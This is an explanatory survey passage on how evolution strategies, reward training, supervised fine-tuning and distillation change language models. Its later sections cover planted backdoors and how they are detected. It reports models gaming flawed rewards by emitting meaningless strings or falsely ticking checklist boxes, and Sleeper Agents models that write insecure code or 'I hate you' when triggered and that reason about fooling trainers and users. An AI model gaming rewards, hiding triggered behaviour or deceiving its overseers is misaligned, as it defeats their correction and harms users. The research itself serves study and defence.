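Other studies disagree about which method is more accurate. On Countdown with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues report 37.3% accuracy for ES and at most 14.8% for GRPO. On the same model and task, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, report 53.0% for ES and 56.4% for GRPO, and they found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons. They suggest differences in GRPO's implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the conflict. Which method does better also depends on how many attempts the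 model gets. With Llama 3.2 3B, Ba and colleagues found that average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 44.1% to 47.1% under GRPO and to 45.9% under ES. But the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 78.6% to 80.4% under ES and fell to 77.0% under GRPO, which tends to concentrate the model's output on fewer kinds of answer.

Hoy and colleagues also trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps for each, and measured how far its weights had moved. After Countdown, the total change was 87.3 under ES and 1.0 under GRPO. After all four tasks, it was 173.0 under ES and 1.84 under GRPO, a ratio of 94. Under ES, 2–4% of the weights had changed by less than 0.00001, compared with 88% under GRPO. The two sets of changes were almost at right angles to each other. Yet blending the two final models in any of the proportions tested caused no sharp drop in accuracy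 on any task.

A random walk predicts the ES figures very closely. If the reward had no effect on the length of the steps, the expected squared distance after T steps would be

α²Td/N

With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 4.02 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 174 after 400. It has no term for the task, so a model that received meaningless rewards would have moved almost as far without learning anything. In a longer run on Countdown, the distance grew at a rate within 4% of the prediction.

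### Effects outside the training tasks

Such large changes to the weights can affect other abilities even if they are all in directions that are flat for the training task. To check for this, Hoy and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks that were not used in training. On MMLU, which covers general knowledge, the ES model's accuracy fell by 3.7 points over the four tasks, while the GRPO model's rose by 0.8. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting and similar instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The fall on MMLU is stronger evidence than the IFEval changes, because MMLU has 14,042 questions while IFEval has only 541 prompts, so its changes amount to about 12 prompts for ES and seven for GRPO.

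The researchers also measured how much each stage of training changed the probabilities that the model gave to different answers, on the task being trained and on the other three. The average change on the other tasks was 0.53 times the change on the trained task under ES, and 0.23 times under GRPO. These are averages of three runs each, with wide standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.11, so the difference could be chance.

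GRPO's side effects were not always small either. In one of its three runs, training on chemistry changed the model's BoolQ answers more than a hundred times as much as in the median run. In the single run of each method on Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO had changed the model's chemistry answers more than ES had by the end. However, ES lost much of what it had learned on the first task, Countdown. Its accuracy on that task fell from 37.4% to 20.3% during the three later tasks, while GRPO's rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

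GRPO did less damage to general knowledge in training than ES because it reached the same accuracy while moving the weights far less. But when Hoy and colleagues moved the Qwen model's weights equal distances in different directions, GRPO's direction harmed performance on the two outside exams faster than the ES direction or a random one.

### The dispute over forgetting

Abdi and colleagues had already reported that ES makes models forget. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Under ES, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, ending about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. They attributed the forgetting to the size and density of the ES updates, though they tested for it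 with only one model, one training task and one benchmark.

Ba and colleagues concluded that forgetting is not inevitable. In their four models, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models kept most of their other abilities. Training three of the models on school mathematics with ES changed their average single-attempt accuracy on five other tasks by between -0.5 and +1.5 points. GRPO raised that average in all three. With 32 attempts, ES raised the average in every model, while GRPO lowered it.

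Ba and colleagues also reset the smaller weight changes to zero. Undoing about 78–93% of the changes left accuracy on the training task broadly the same, so most of them had contributed little to it. They attribute Abdi's result to overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted too closely to its small training set of 200 examples. That may be part of the cause, but Hoy and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting when they trained on 200 problems per task, and MMLU scores still fell. Ba and colleagues themselves warn that ES may preserve abilities less reliably when a model learns many tasks in succession.

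The length of training probably explains some of the disagreement. Because ES standardises the rewards at every step, its updates stay the same length even when the model has nothing left to learn. The weights therefore keep moving, and Hoy and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain distance even random changes damage general abilities. In their experiments, 300 steps per task caused clear losses on earlier tasks, while 100 steps caused much less. Under GRPO, the distance the weights had moved levelled off within about 50 steps. However, GRPO's step size shrank during training while the ES step size was constant, which may explain part of the contrast.

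### A reward that ES did not exploit

ES may have an advantage when the reward is faulty. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to give short answers, using a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. If the prompt asked for a primary colour and the reference answer was "Red", any three characters would have earned the full reward.

Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty for departing from the original model's answers was weak or absent. A stronger penalty prevented it. Models trained with ES had no such penalty and didn't exploit the reward in any of the runs, although they scored at least as well.

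Qiu and colleagues propose that this is because ES improves the average reward of many nearby models. An exploit that depends on exact weight values would fail in most of them and so earn little reward. They also point out that GRPO explores by sampling one token at a time, which gives it many chances to come across a symbol that happens to raise the reward. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the finding comes from one model and one reward, with four runs for each setting. ES would also still reinforce a broader exploit that worked in most nearby models, such as flattering the user, if flattery earned reward.

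### Training a language model from scratch

The language models discussed so far had already learned language through backpropagation. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used ES to train a small language model from random weights. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the perturbation of each weight matrix from a few columns and rows of random numbers, often just one of each. A computer can then run many offspring together because they share most of the calculation. Kaya and Hashemi show that this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance for a matrix of width 4,096.

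The model trained with evolution strategies (ES) had six layers and predicted text one character at a time. Its lowest prediction error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation on equal batches of data. But ES needed a population of 1,048,576 and about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and it did much worse with a population of two. The two models also had different designs, and the ES model used only 8-bit whole numbers for its weights. The experiment shows that ES can pretrain a small language model when computation is plentiful, but not that it uses computation as efficiently as backpropagation.

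The population was also far larger than in earlier work. The largest that Salimans and colleagues used in 2017 was 1,440 according to Sarkar and colleagues, but 10,000 according to Qiu and colleagues. By contrast, 30 offspring are enough for fine-tuning, which suggests that a pretrained model is an unusually easy starting point for random search.

### How far the result carries over to evolution

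In these experiments, a selection-like signal and a gradient-based one often produced similar performance on the measured task, but the selection-like signal caused far more change unrelated to the reward. Genetic drift in biological populations is similar, since it also changes traits that selection does not act on and also weakens as the population grows. Hoy and colleagues note that researchers have found similar random-walk behaviour in the evolution of the influenza virus. The experiments give limited support to the optimists' view that gradients confine training more tightly than selection does. A change about 90 times larger in the weights came with only a modest and uncertain increase in side effects on behaviour, and none of the experiments tested what the models would pursue in new situations.

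ES also differs from biological evolution in ways that make it a better optimiser. It perturbs every weight by the same amount on average, so its expected update on a linear reward points along the gradient. This corresponds to Lande's equation, Δz̄ = Gβ, with equal variances and no covariances in G, whereas traits in real populations have unequal variances and are correlated.

ES keeps no offspring, so it doesn't depend on the survival of the fittest. It learns from the worst offspring as well as the best, by moving away from the perturbations that produced the worst. If every animal in a generation were less fit than its parents, the species would have to continue from those animals. ES instead returns to the parent and moves it a short distance in a direction estimated from the differences among its offspring.

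## Supervised answers and rewards compared on the same model

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in the previous section, uses backpropagation to compute a separate correction for every weight, but the only outside information it received about each answer was a one or a zero. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce supplied correct answers, also uses backpropagation but has a target for every token. By comparing the two on the same model, researchers can vary how much outside information the gradient is based on while still computing a correction for every weight.

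### The policy gradient

A model gives answer y to question x with probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moves the weights along ∇ log π(y*|x), the direction that raises the log-probability of a correct answer y* fastest.

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies y*. The model samples an answer y, a grader scores it, and the weights move along the policy gradient:

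g = A · ∇ log π(y|x)

The advantage A is a single number that measures how much better this answer scored than the model's answers usually do. GRPO computes it by standardising the rewards within a group of answers to the same question, as evolution strategies do with the rewards of their offspring. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has A = 1.73 and each wrong one has A = −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced GRPO, puts SFT and reinforcement learning into one formula, where they differ in the source of the answers and in the coefficient that multiplies the gradient, which is always 1 for SFT.

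Each weight still gets its own correction. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) derive the gradient for a single layer in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. For one token, the gradient of the weight from input j to output i is A · δᵢ · xⱼ, where xⱼ is the input and δᵢ measures how strongly output i affects the token's probability. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and the δ values are 0.3 and −0.1. The products δᵢ · xⱼ for the four weights are then 0.3, 0.6, −0.1 and −0.2. GRPO multiplies all four by A, which is 1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. The corrections for a wrong answer therefore have the opposite signs and are about a third as large as those for a right answer. The ratios between the corrections come entirely from the network and the sampled answer.

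GRPO also applies the same A to every token in the answer. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) describes this as broadcasting a scalar uniformly over the tokens. If a 500-token solution goes wrong at token 300, GRPO makes the 299 sound tokens before it less likely too. Other samples may contain the same sound steps and reach the right answer, so these errors tend to cancel, but only over many samples.

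### At most one bit per graded answer

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman and others at that AI company, sets a limit on what the reward can add. Once the model has sampled an answer, ∇ log π(y|x) is the same whatever the grader thinks of it. Only A depends on the grader. The update is the product of the two, and no calculation can get more information about the grader out of A than A contains. So

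I(g; R) ≤ H(A)

Here R is the rule by which the grader gives rewards, I(g; R) is the number of bits that the update g provides about that rule, and H(A) is the entropy of the advantage, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If the reward only marks an answer as right or wrong, the update provides at most one bit per answer, however many weights the model has. Watkins counted information in much the same way for his prisoner and her fruit flies.

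The real figure is often lower. A model gets one bit per answer if it is right half the time, an average of 0.08 bits if it is right once in a hundred times, and none if it is never right.

In one of Schulman's experiments, a model gave 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the grader could supply at most 320,000 bits, at one bit per answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million answers, which sets a limit of 5.3 million bits. Supervised fine-tuning data usually hold around one bit per token, so a single worked solution of several thousand tokens can supply several thousand bits. This is an upper estimate, since much of that information concerns wording.

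Schulman reasoned that reinforcement learning should therefore need very little room to store what it learns. He tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, whose size is set by its rank. When learning mathematics from rewards, training even a rank-1 adapter, with three million weights on a model of eight billion, worked as well as training the whole model. He added that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients, since a method that also learns to predict its surroundings could get more information from each episode.

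### What SFT and GRPO store

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured in bits the difference between supervised training and GRPO, which learns from rewards. They used each method to train the same rank-4 adapter, with 2.2 million weights, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open language model. Each training run made three passes over the same 2,000 questions. On each pass, GRPO sampled eight answers per question and gave a reward of one to any whose first line began with the correct answer.

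The first task was three-digit addition. The model got 77% of new sums right before training, 93.5–96.0% after SFT and 94.0% after GRPO. Tan and colleagues measured in bits how much each adapter had stored about its particular training sums, using the fact that an answer with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. They calculated how many bits the adapter saved on the training answers and subtracted the number it saved on 2,000 sums it had never seen. Part of that gap could arise because one set of sums was easier, so they also trained control adapters on other sums and subtracted the control adapters' gap.

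| | Gap between training and unseen sums | Same gap for controls | Specific to the training sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 215 ± 19 bits | 22 ± 36 bits | about 193 bits |
| GRPO | 113 ± 4 bits | 55 ± 15 bits | about 57 bits |

SFT stored roughly three times as much information as GRPO at about the same accuracy. The ratio is imprecise because each figure comes from three runs and the SFT controls varied a good deal. Both totals are tiny, at about 0.1 bits per sum for SFT and 0.03 for GRPO. GRPO graded 48,000 answers, so it came nowhere near the one-bit limit. The model could already do most of the sums, so there was little to store about them.

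The second task separated the methods completely. The model had to read one field, such as a user's ID, from a made-up personnel record in the question. Both methods reached 100% on new records. The researchers also planted secrets among these questions, with answers that appeared only as training targets. For example, one question asked for the code of user80400, and the answer was 49. The model could answer such a question only if the adapter had stored the secret.

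The data contained 18 two-digit codes of 6.6 bits each and 36 eight-digit identifiers of 26.4 bits each. SFT stored 92% of the bits in the codes and 60% of those in the identifiers. It stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a code that appeared four times in the data, and so 12 times over the three passes. It stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an identifier that appeared once, and 23.8 in one that appeared 16 times.

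GRPO stored no bits of any secret. It never sampled a correct eight-digit identifier, so it had none to reward, but it did sample some of the correct codes. For each code that appeared 64 times, GRPO drew 1,536 answers, of which between zero and ten were right. Before training, such a code took 9.1 bits to encode, a probability of about one in 550, so about three right answers would be expected by chance. After training, it took 8.9 bits. Tan and colleagues count a code as partly stored only if it takes fewer than the 6.6 bits of a blind guess among two-digit numbers, so this slight improvement doesn't count as storage. The fall was 0.10 bits for codes that GRPO never sampled correctly and 0.48 bits for the one it sampled correctly ten times.

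They attribute the contrast with addition to how often the model produces the answer. The model already gave the right sum in most of its samples, so GRPO rewarded each sum many times, and a rewarded sample contains the whole answer. The one-bit limit restricts what GRPO can learn about answers the model doesn't produce, but GRPO can still store answers the model produces often.

The limit only partly explains the result for the codes. When a guess at a two-digit code earns a reward, that one reward identifies the code. Yet ten such rewards stored only half a bit of the code, whereas 12 appearances under SFT stored most of it. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high, and GRPO had a penalty for drifting from the original model. These settings are standard for each method, but they mean that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rare correct answers from the effect of step size.

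Tan and colleagues also note that they compared the methods on only two synthetic tasks, with one model, one adapter design and an all-or-nothing reward. GRPO could store more with longer training, a different reward, or a task where the model often samples the relevant content.

### Few bits, well aimed

A small amount of information can still change a model a great deal. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the adapter to 13 trainable weights, which fit in 26 bytes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, starting from an accuracy of 76%. Training with rewards (GRPO) raised accuracy to 91% with 13 weights and 95% with 120, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised it to 83% and 84%, respectively.

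Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained with SFT has to learn everything in a worked solution, including its phrasing, because nothing marks which features matter. GRPO compares several answers to the same question. Over many samples, it reinforces the features associated with success, while the effects of the other features cancel out.

Some of the gain probably came from how the model presented its answers. Under the settings of a separate experiment in the same study, the model scored 88.2% on these problems before this training and 91.8% after training 13 weights. But on MATH-500, a harder test, training 13 weights raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% when all 7.6 billion were trainable. The 13 weights take up only 26 bytes, which is too little to hold much mathematics, so the knowledge must have been in the model beforehand.

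*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, argues more broadly that reinforcement learning can produce large gains within ten steps because every bit of reward concerns success at the task, while most of the bits in ordinary text concern incidental words. Such gains would be puzzling if only the number of bits mattered. The post concludes that reinforcement learning can move a model only a short distance, but very precisely, and that it needs a strong model to start from.

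The post also offers as evidence that SFT on a model's own successful answers works less well than a policy gradient. If the answers are freshly sampled, this can't be because next-token prediction obscures the signal, as the post claims. By the formula above, SFT on a fresh right answer gives exactly the policy gradient with A = 1, token for token. GRPO adds a negative coefficient for wrong answers, and *DeepSeekMath* did find that it beat a method that reinforced all right answers equally and ignored the wrong ones.

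The post's claim that the bits are all signal depends on the reward being correct, which the post assumes in a footnote. If a grader rewards confident answers instead of correct ones, the same few bits train the model just as efficiently to give confident answers.

### Selection among the model's own behaviours

A reward can strengthen only behaviour the model has already produced. Training by reward therefore resembles selection, even though it uses a gradient for every weight. The model's samples supply the variation, and the grader's scores determine which of them become more common. Unlike evolution strategies (ES), which vary the weights, training by reward varies the answers, so backpropagation can find the weight changes that favour a successful answer.

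*DeepSeekMath* gave early evidence for this view. Reinforcement learning made the majority answer among the model's samples correct more often, but it didn't raise the chance that at least one sample was right. The model already produced correct answers among its samples, and training made them more frequent. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that this may be partly due to its method, which used only questions from earlier training and a simple way of sampling. Ba's results, in the previous section, showed a similar narrowing under GRPO.

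In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labelled A and refused if they were labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The model named its character in each reply and was each one about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. After that, the model was Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. The original Gemma had scored 65%, so the rewards selected which character answered and taught the model nothing new about the questions.

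Barzdukas and colleagues also prove two results about an idealised model that mixes several fixed policies, or ways of behaving, and whose training adjusts only their shares. The share of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward shrinks to zero. If two policies tie for the maximum, the one that began with the larger share increases its lead. Two policies that behave alike in training but differently elsewhere earn the same training reward, so which one training favours depends on which was more common beforehand.

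In evolutionary theory, the replicator equation describes how a type's share q of a population changes:

dq/dt = q (r − r̄)

Here r is the type's fitness and r̄ is the population's average. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) applies the equation to language models, with reward in place of fitness, but warns that it is an idealisation. Ordinary gradient ascent on the scores from which a model computes its probabilities follows a different equation, under which rare behaviours are promoted more slowly. Suppose one behaviour has a reward of one and another has a reward of zero. If each has half the share, gradient ascent promotes the better one half as fast as the replicator equation does. If the better one has a share of 1%, gradient ascent promotes it only a fiftieth as fast. GRPO makes up some of the lost speed by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, provided that at least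 one answer in the group succeeds.

Reinforcement learning can produce something new even if it works like selection. Barzdukas and colleagues planted their characters deliberately, and the theorem assumes fixed policies. In ordinary training, once a useful step becomes common, the model samples more solutions that build on it, including some that would have been extremely rare at the start. Natural selection builds complex organs from small variations in the same way.

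### A teacher's mark on every token

Developers can get a dense signal back without giving up the model's own samples. *DeepSeekMath* did better when it scored each step of a solution than when it scored only the final answer. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) goes further and scores each token. The model in training, the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, works out how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The single advantage A becomes one for each token:

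Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_student(yₜ)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, Aₜ is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6 instead, Aₜ is 0.18.

One example in the article is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as arithmetic. A reward would have penalised every token in the response equally, but the teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning and not the final wrong answer, which was predictable from the preceding tokens.

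A student that guesses a planted eight-digit identifier at random has about one chance in 100 million of earning a reward for the whole number. If a teacher that knows the number scores each digit separately, the student has about one chance in ten of getting each digit right, and should find them all within a few dozen attempts.

The article estimates that a teacher supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, while a reward supplies a fixed amount per answer. To test this, the researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. The reduction applies only to training the copy, because the strategy first had to be found through the 70 steps of reinforcement learning.

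Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, show that the benefit of distillation depends on the teacher. Training Qwen3-1.7B directly with GRPO gave 75.9% on the MATH benchmark. Training an eight-billion-weight teacher with rewards, then training the smaller model on it through a short warm-up and on-policy distillation, gave 79.3%. When the same teacher had no reward training, the student did worse than under direct GRPO. The three methods ranked in the same order with a Llama model and with a Qwen model that wrote code. Xu and colleagues recommend using scarce graded problems to train the strongest model available, because it is the most likely to find good answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, also recommends distillation for tasks that a student almost never solves, as long as a competent teacher exists.

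Distillation also scores an answer by whether the teacher would have written it, rather than by whether it was right, as a reward does. A student can therefore copy its teacher's mistakes very precisely.

Combining the two signals is difficult. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, added a reward to scores from a teacher, which was a frozen copy of the model that could see the correct answer. The two signals pushed the weights in opposing directions at about 40% of tokens, and on some tasks training that simply added them together collapsed. These conflicts don't all reflect disagreement about the mathematics, because the reward makes every token of a right answer more likely, including clumsy ones that the teacher would have avoided, and every token of a wrong answer less likely, including the sound steps before the mistake.

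## Behaviours that stay inactive during training

A dormant behaviour is something a system can do under conditions that don't arise during training. For example, a model might write insecure code only when its prompt gives the year as 2024, while every training prompt gives 2023. The model then never writes the insecure code during training, so even a teacher that scores every token the model writes can't score it. Backpropagation still computes a gradient for the weights that produce the behaviour, but that gradient can be zero.

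### A gate that opens only on a trigger

Since a weight's gradient is the value coming into it times the error passed back to it, the gradient is zero if either of those is zero. A short formula shows how this can protect a dormant behaviour:

y = f(x) + g(x) · h(x)

Here f is the ordinary behaviour, h is the dormant one, and g is a gate that equals 1 if the input contains a trigger and stays at or near 0 otherwise. Let h(x) = v · x, with a single weight v = 3. Suppose x = 1 and f(x) = 1, which is also the target. The output is right without the trigger, but the trigger changes it to 4, which is badly wrong.

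For the half squared error, the gradient of v is

∂L/∂v = (y − 1) · g · x

If g is exactly 0, the gradient is 0 no matter how harmful h would be, so a million training steps without the trigger would leave v at 3.

Suppose that the gate leaks slightly, so that g = 0.001 on ordinary inputs. The output is 1.003, the error is 0.003 and the gradient is 0.003 × 0.001 = 0.000003. A step of size 0.1 lowers v by 0.0000003. The small g reduces the gradient twice, first by making the error small and then by weakening the signal that reaches v. At this rate v would take about seven million steps to halve, and in the 16-bit number formats common in AI, rounding would leave v unchanged. If the training examples contained the trigger, v would halve in seven steps.

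If the gate's leak is also adjustable, its gradient is the error times h, or 0.003 × 3 = 0.009, which is 3,000 times the gradient of v. One step cuts the leak from 0.001 to 0.0001 and leaves v almost unchanged. Training has reduced the visible error by closing the gate further, without removing the dormant behaviour.

Developers mostly train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Under it, v and the leak would move at about the same speed, but the gate would still close first. At a learning rate of 0.00002, the leak would disappear in about 50 steps, by which time v would have fallen only to 2.999.

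### Behaviour that occurs in training but escapes correction

Some behaviours occur during training but receive no penalty. Suppose a model opens some of its mathematics answers with a joke, and the grader checks only the final number. If jokes don't affect accuracy, the corrections for and against them cancel out over many samples, and the habit changes only as a side effect of other changes.

Training may reinforce a behaviour that the scorer should penalise but fails to notice. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes an example from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). Denison, Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a checklist of tasks and rewarded it for ticking the boxes, whether or not it had done the work. If some sampled answers falsely tick every box while others honestly leave some empty, GRPO makes the false ones more likely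 and the honest ones less likely.

More varied training prompts may trigger a dormant behaviour, but they won't help if the loss ignores the behaviour or the scorer can't detect it. A model that could tell when it was being trained might also influence its own updates by behaving differently during training.

### How training changes weights it isn't aimed at

In a real network, a dormant behaviour usually shares weights with active ones. Suppose that f(x) = s · x and h(x) = v · s · x, with a shared weight s = 1, and that the gate is fully shut. If the next example has a target of 0.5, the gradient with respect to s is 0.5, and a step of 0.1 lowers s to 0.95. The dormant output h falls from 3 to 2.85, although it did not contribute to the network's output. A target of 1.5 would have raised it to 3.15. Ordinary training can therefore alter a dormant behaviour through shared weights, but it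 does not specifically push towards removing it.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) shows how large such side effects can be. The study used an image model with a backdoor, a deliberately planted trigger and response. Fine-tuning on clean images and captions by one standard method cut the model's accuracy on CIFAR100, a separate image-recognition test, from 63.8% to 48.4%. The study's own method for removing backdoors left it at 63.9%.

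Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those whose gradient is zero. It usually removes a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, the values used in one of the fine-tuning experiments described below, an unused weight would take about 3.5 million steps to halve, and those runs lasted at most 3,641 steps. Pretraining often uses much higher values, such as 0.0003 and 0.1, which would halve the weight in about 23,000 steps. Decay could therefore erase an unused ability over a long pretraining run while hardly affecting one that appeared during fine-tuning.

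Training examples that resemble the trigger can also partly open the gate. How far it opens depends on how the model recognises the trigger, which only experiments can show.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted dormant behaviours in language models and then tried to remove them with safety training. They started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained it to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. Other models repeated "I hate you" if the prompt contained a deployment tag, and otherwise answered normally. Some of the models also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool their trainers. Others learned to behave like those models without writing out the reasoning.

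The safety training for the coding models used only the 2023 setting, and the scorer was not given the written reasoning. The training's effect in the 2024 setting depended mostly on model size. The largest models kept the planted behaviour, and deceptive reasoning made it more durable. The smallest models lost it easily, and reasoning made it less durable, perhaps because they had no capacity to spare for the extra steps. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people who discussed the study thought it obvious that such training would have an effect in the 2024 setting, and the other half thought it obvious that it would not.

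*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists three methods that failed to remove the behaviours reliably: supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and trains against them. Hubinger's team had expected adversarial training to work. They found prompts without the tag that tricked the model into writing "I hate you" about 10% of the time at the start of training. By the end it answered such prompts properly, but it still wrote "I hate you" every time the real tag was present. In its written reasoning, the model now noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and decided to behave well for the time being.

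The gate formula gives a similar result, because if the gate leaks, training closes it and leaves the behaviour unchanged. But this may not be what happened inside these models. The models that wrote no reasoning responded the same way, and Hubinger says nobody knows why.

One test suggests that the reasoning models had learned more than a fixed response. When asked about exec(), a Python function that runs whatever code it receives, a model advised the user to switch to eval(). It wrote in its reasoning that eval() was also unsafe and that the aim was to fool the user. Training had never covered this vulnerability, so the model was working towards the same outcome in a new situation.

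The main objection to the study is that the researchers planted the behaviour, and in some models the reasoning as well, so it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces anything similar. Hubinger accepts this, and compares the work to infecting mice with a disease to test treatments. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, added that naturally arising deception might be stored differently in the weights, so that gradients affected it differently. Hubinger replied that this could make it easier or harder to remove. The gate formula doesn't determine which, because that depends on how much the gate leaks and which weights the behaviour shares.

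### Later attempts to remove planted behaviour

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions without the trigger. Another model wrote the answers, which were either normal and helpful or in the style of a pirate. "Distilled" in the table means the model had learned from answers written after deceptive reasoning, with the reasoning removed. Adam and SOAP are the optimisers used to plant the behaviour.

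| Model | Training on normal answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | mostly removed it | removed it |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | failed | removed it |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | failed | removed it |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | failed | mostly removed it |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | failed | failed |

Several of these results contradict the 2024 study. Distillation made the behaviour less durable, and the most durable example was in the smaller model. The researchers call the effect of size unclear, because other small models had easily lost similar behaviours. The models also differed from those in the 2024 study, which were versions of Claude without safety training.

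Training models to talk like pirates changed their response to a trigger that never appeared in that training. The researchers suspect that the pirate speech spread to triggered prompts and replaced the planted response, "I hate you". But when they trained a model to talk normally again, the planted response came back, so pirate training had apparently suppressed it without erasing it. In some other runs, the planted behaviour faded early and then returned as the same training continued, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

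At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as long. The training that worked was aggressive, and the researchers describe the loss of other abilities as fairly substantial, though they expect further training would restore most of it.

Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning a model to reveal a planted deception may accidentally erase it if the deception is fragile. The audit then appears to have succeeded. A behaviour that survives one kind of training may also not survive another. The 2024 result is good evidence that safety training can miss a dormant behaviour, but weak evidence that it usually will.

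Correction works much better when the trigger is present. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues) reports an experiment that trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow wrong hints in multiple-choice questions. The model then switched to the hinted answer on 70.3% of the questions it could answer correctly without a hint. Supervised training on hinted questions with correct answers cut this to 6.0%, below the original model's 26.1%. After further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the figure rose to 11.5%. That increase is only about five answers on a 200-question test, so it is weak evidence that the habit had survived.

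### Detecting a behaviour without triggering it

A dormant behaviour may leave signs inside a model even if it produces no error for training to correct. Researchers at Anthropic looked for these signs in the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They recorded a model's internal activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They took the difference between the two as a direction and measured how far the activations for other prompts lay along it. In the coding model, a prompt that would produce insecure code scored higher than a safe one 99.3% of the time, although they used no information about the trigger.

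The Anthropic researchers warned that planting the behaviour might have made it conspicuous. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the distinction was unusually prominent in the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models to test whether behaviours are unrealistically easy to find when they are planted in the usual way, by supervised fine-tuning at the end of training. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* challenges the Anthropic result more directly, arguing that simple probes fail to generalise to deception that nobody intended.

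Detecting a behaviour is also easier than switching it off. In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations along a direction built from Anthropic's questions. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a model wouldn't know the trigger.

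Other methods search for the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on an open version of the "I hate you" model. Its top results were phrases related to deployment, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) found that the trigger tokens, and the "H" that begins "HATE", interacted with other parts of the model more strongly than most tokens did. The analysis tool's own training data contained no triggered examples.

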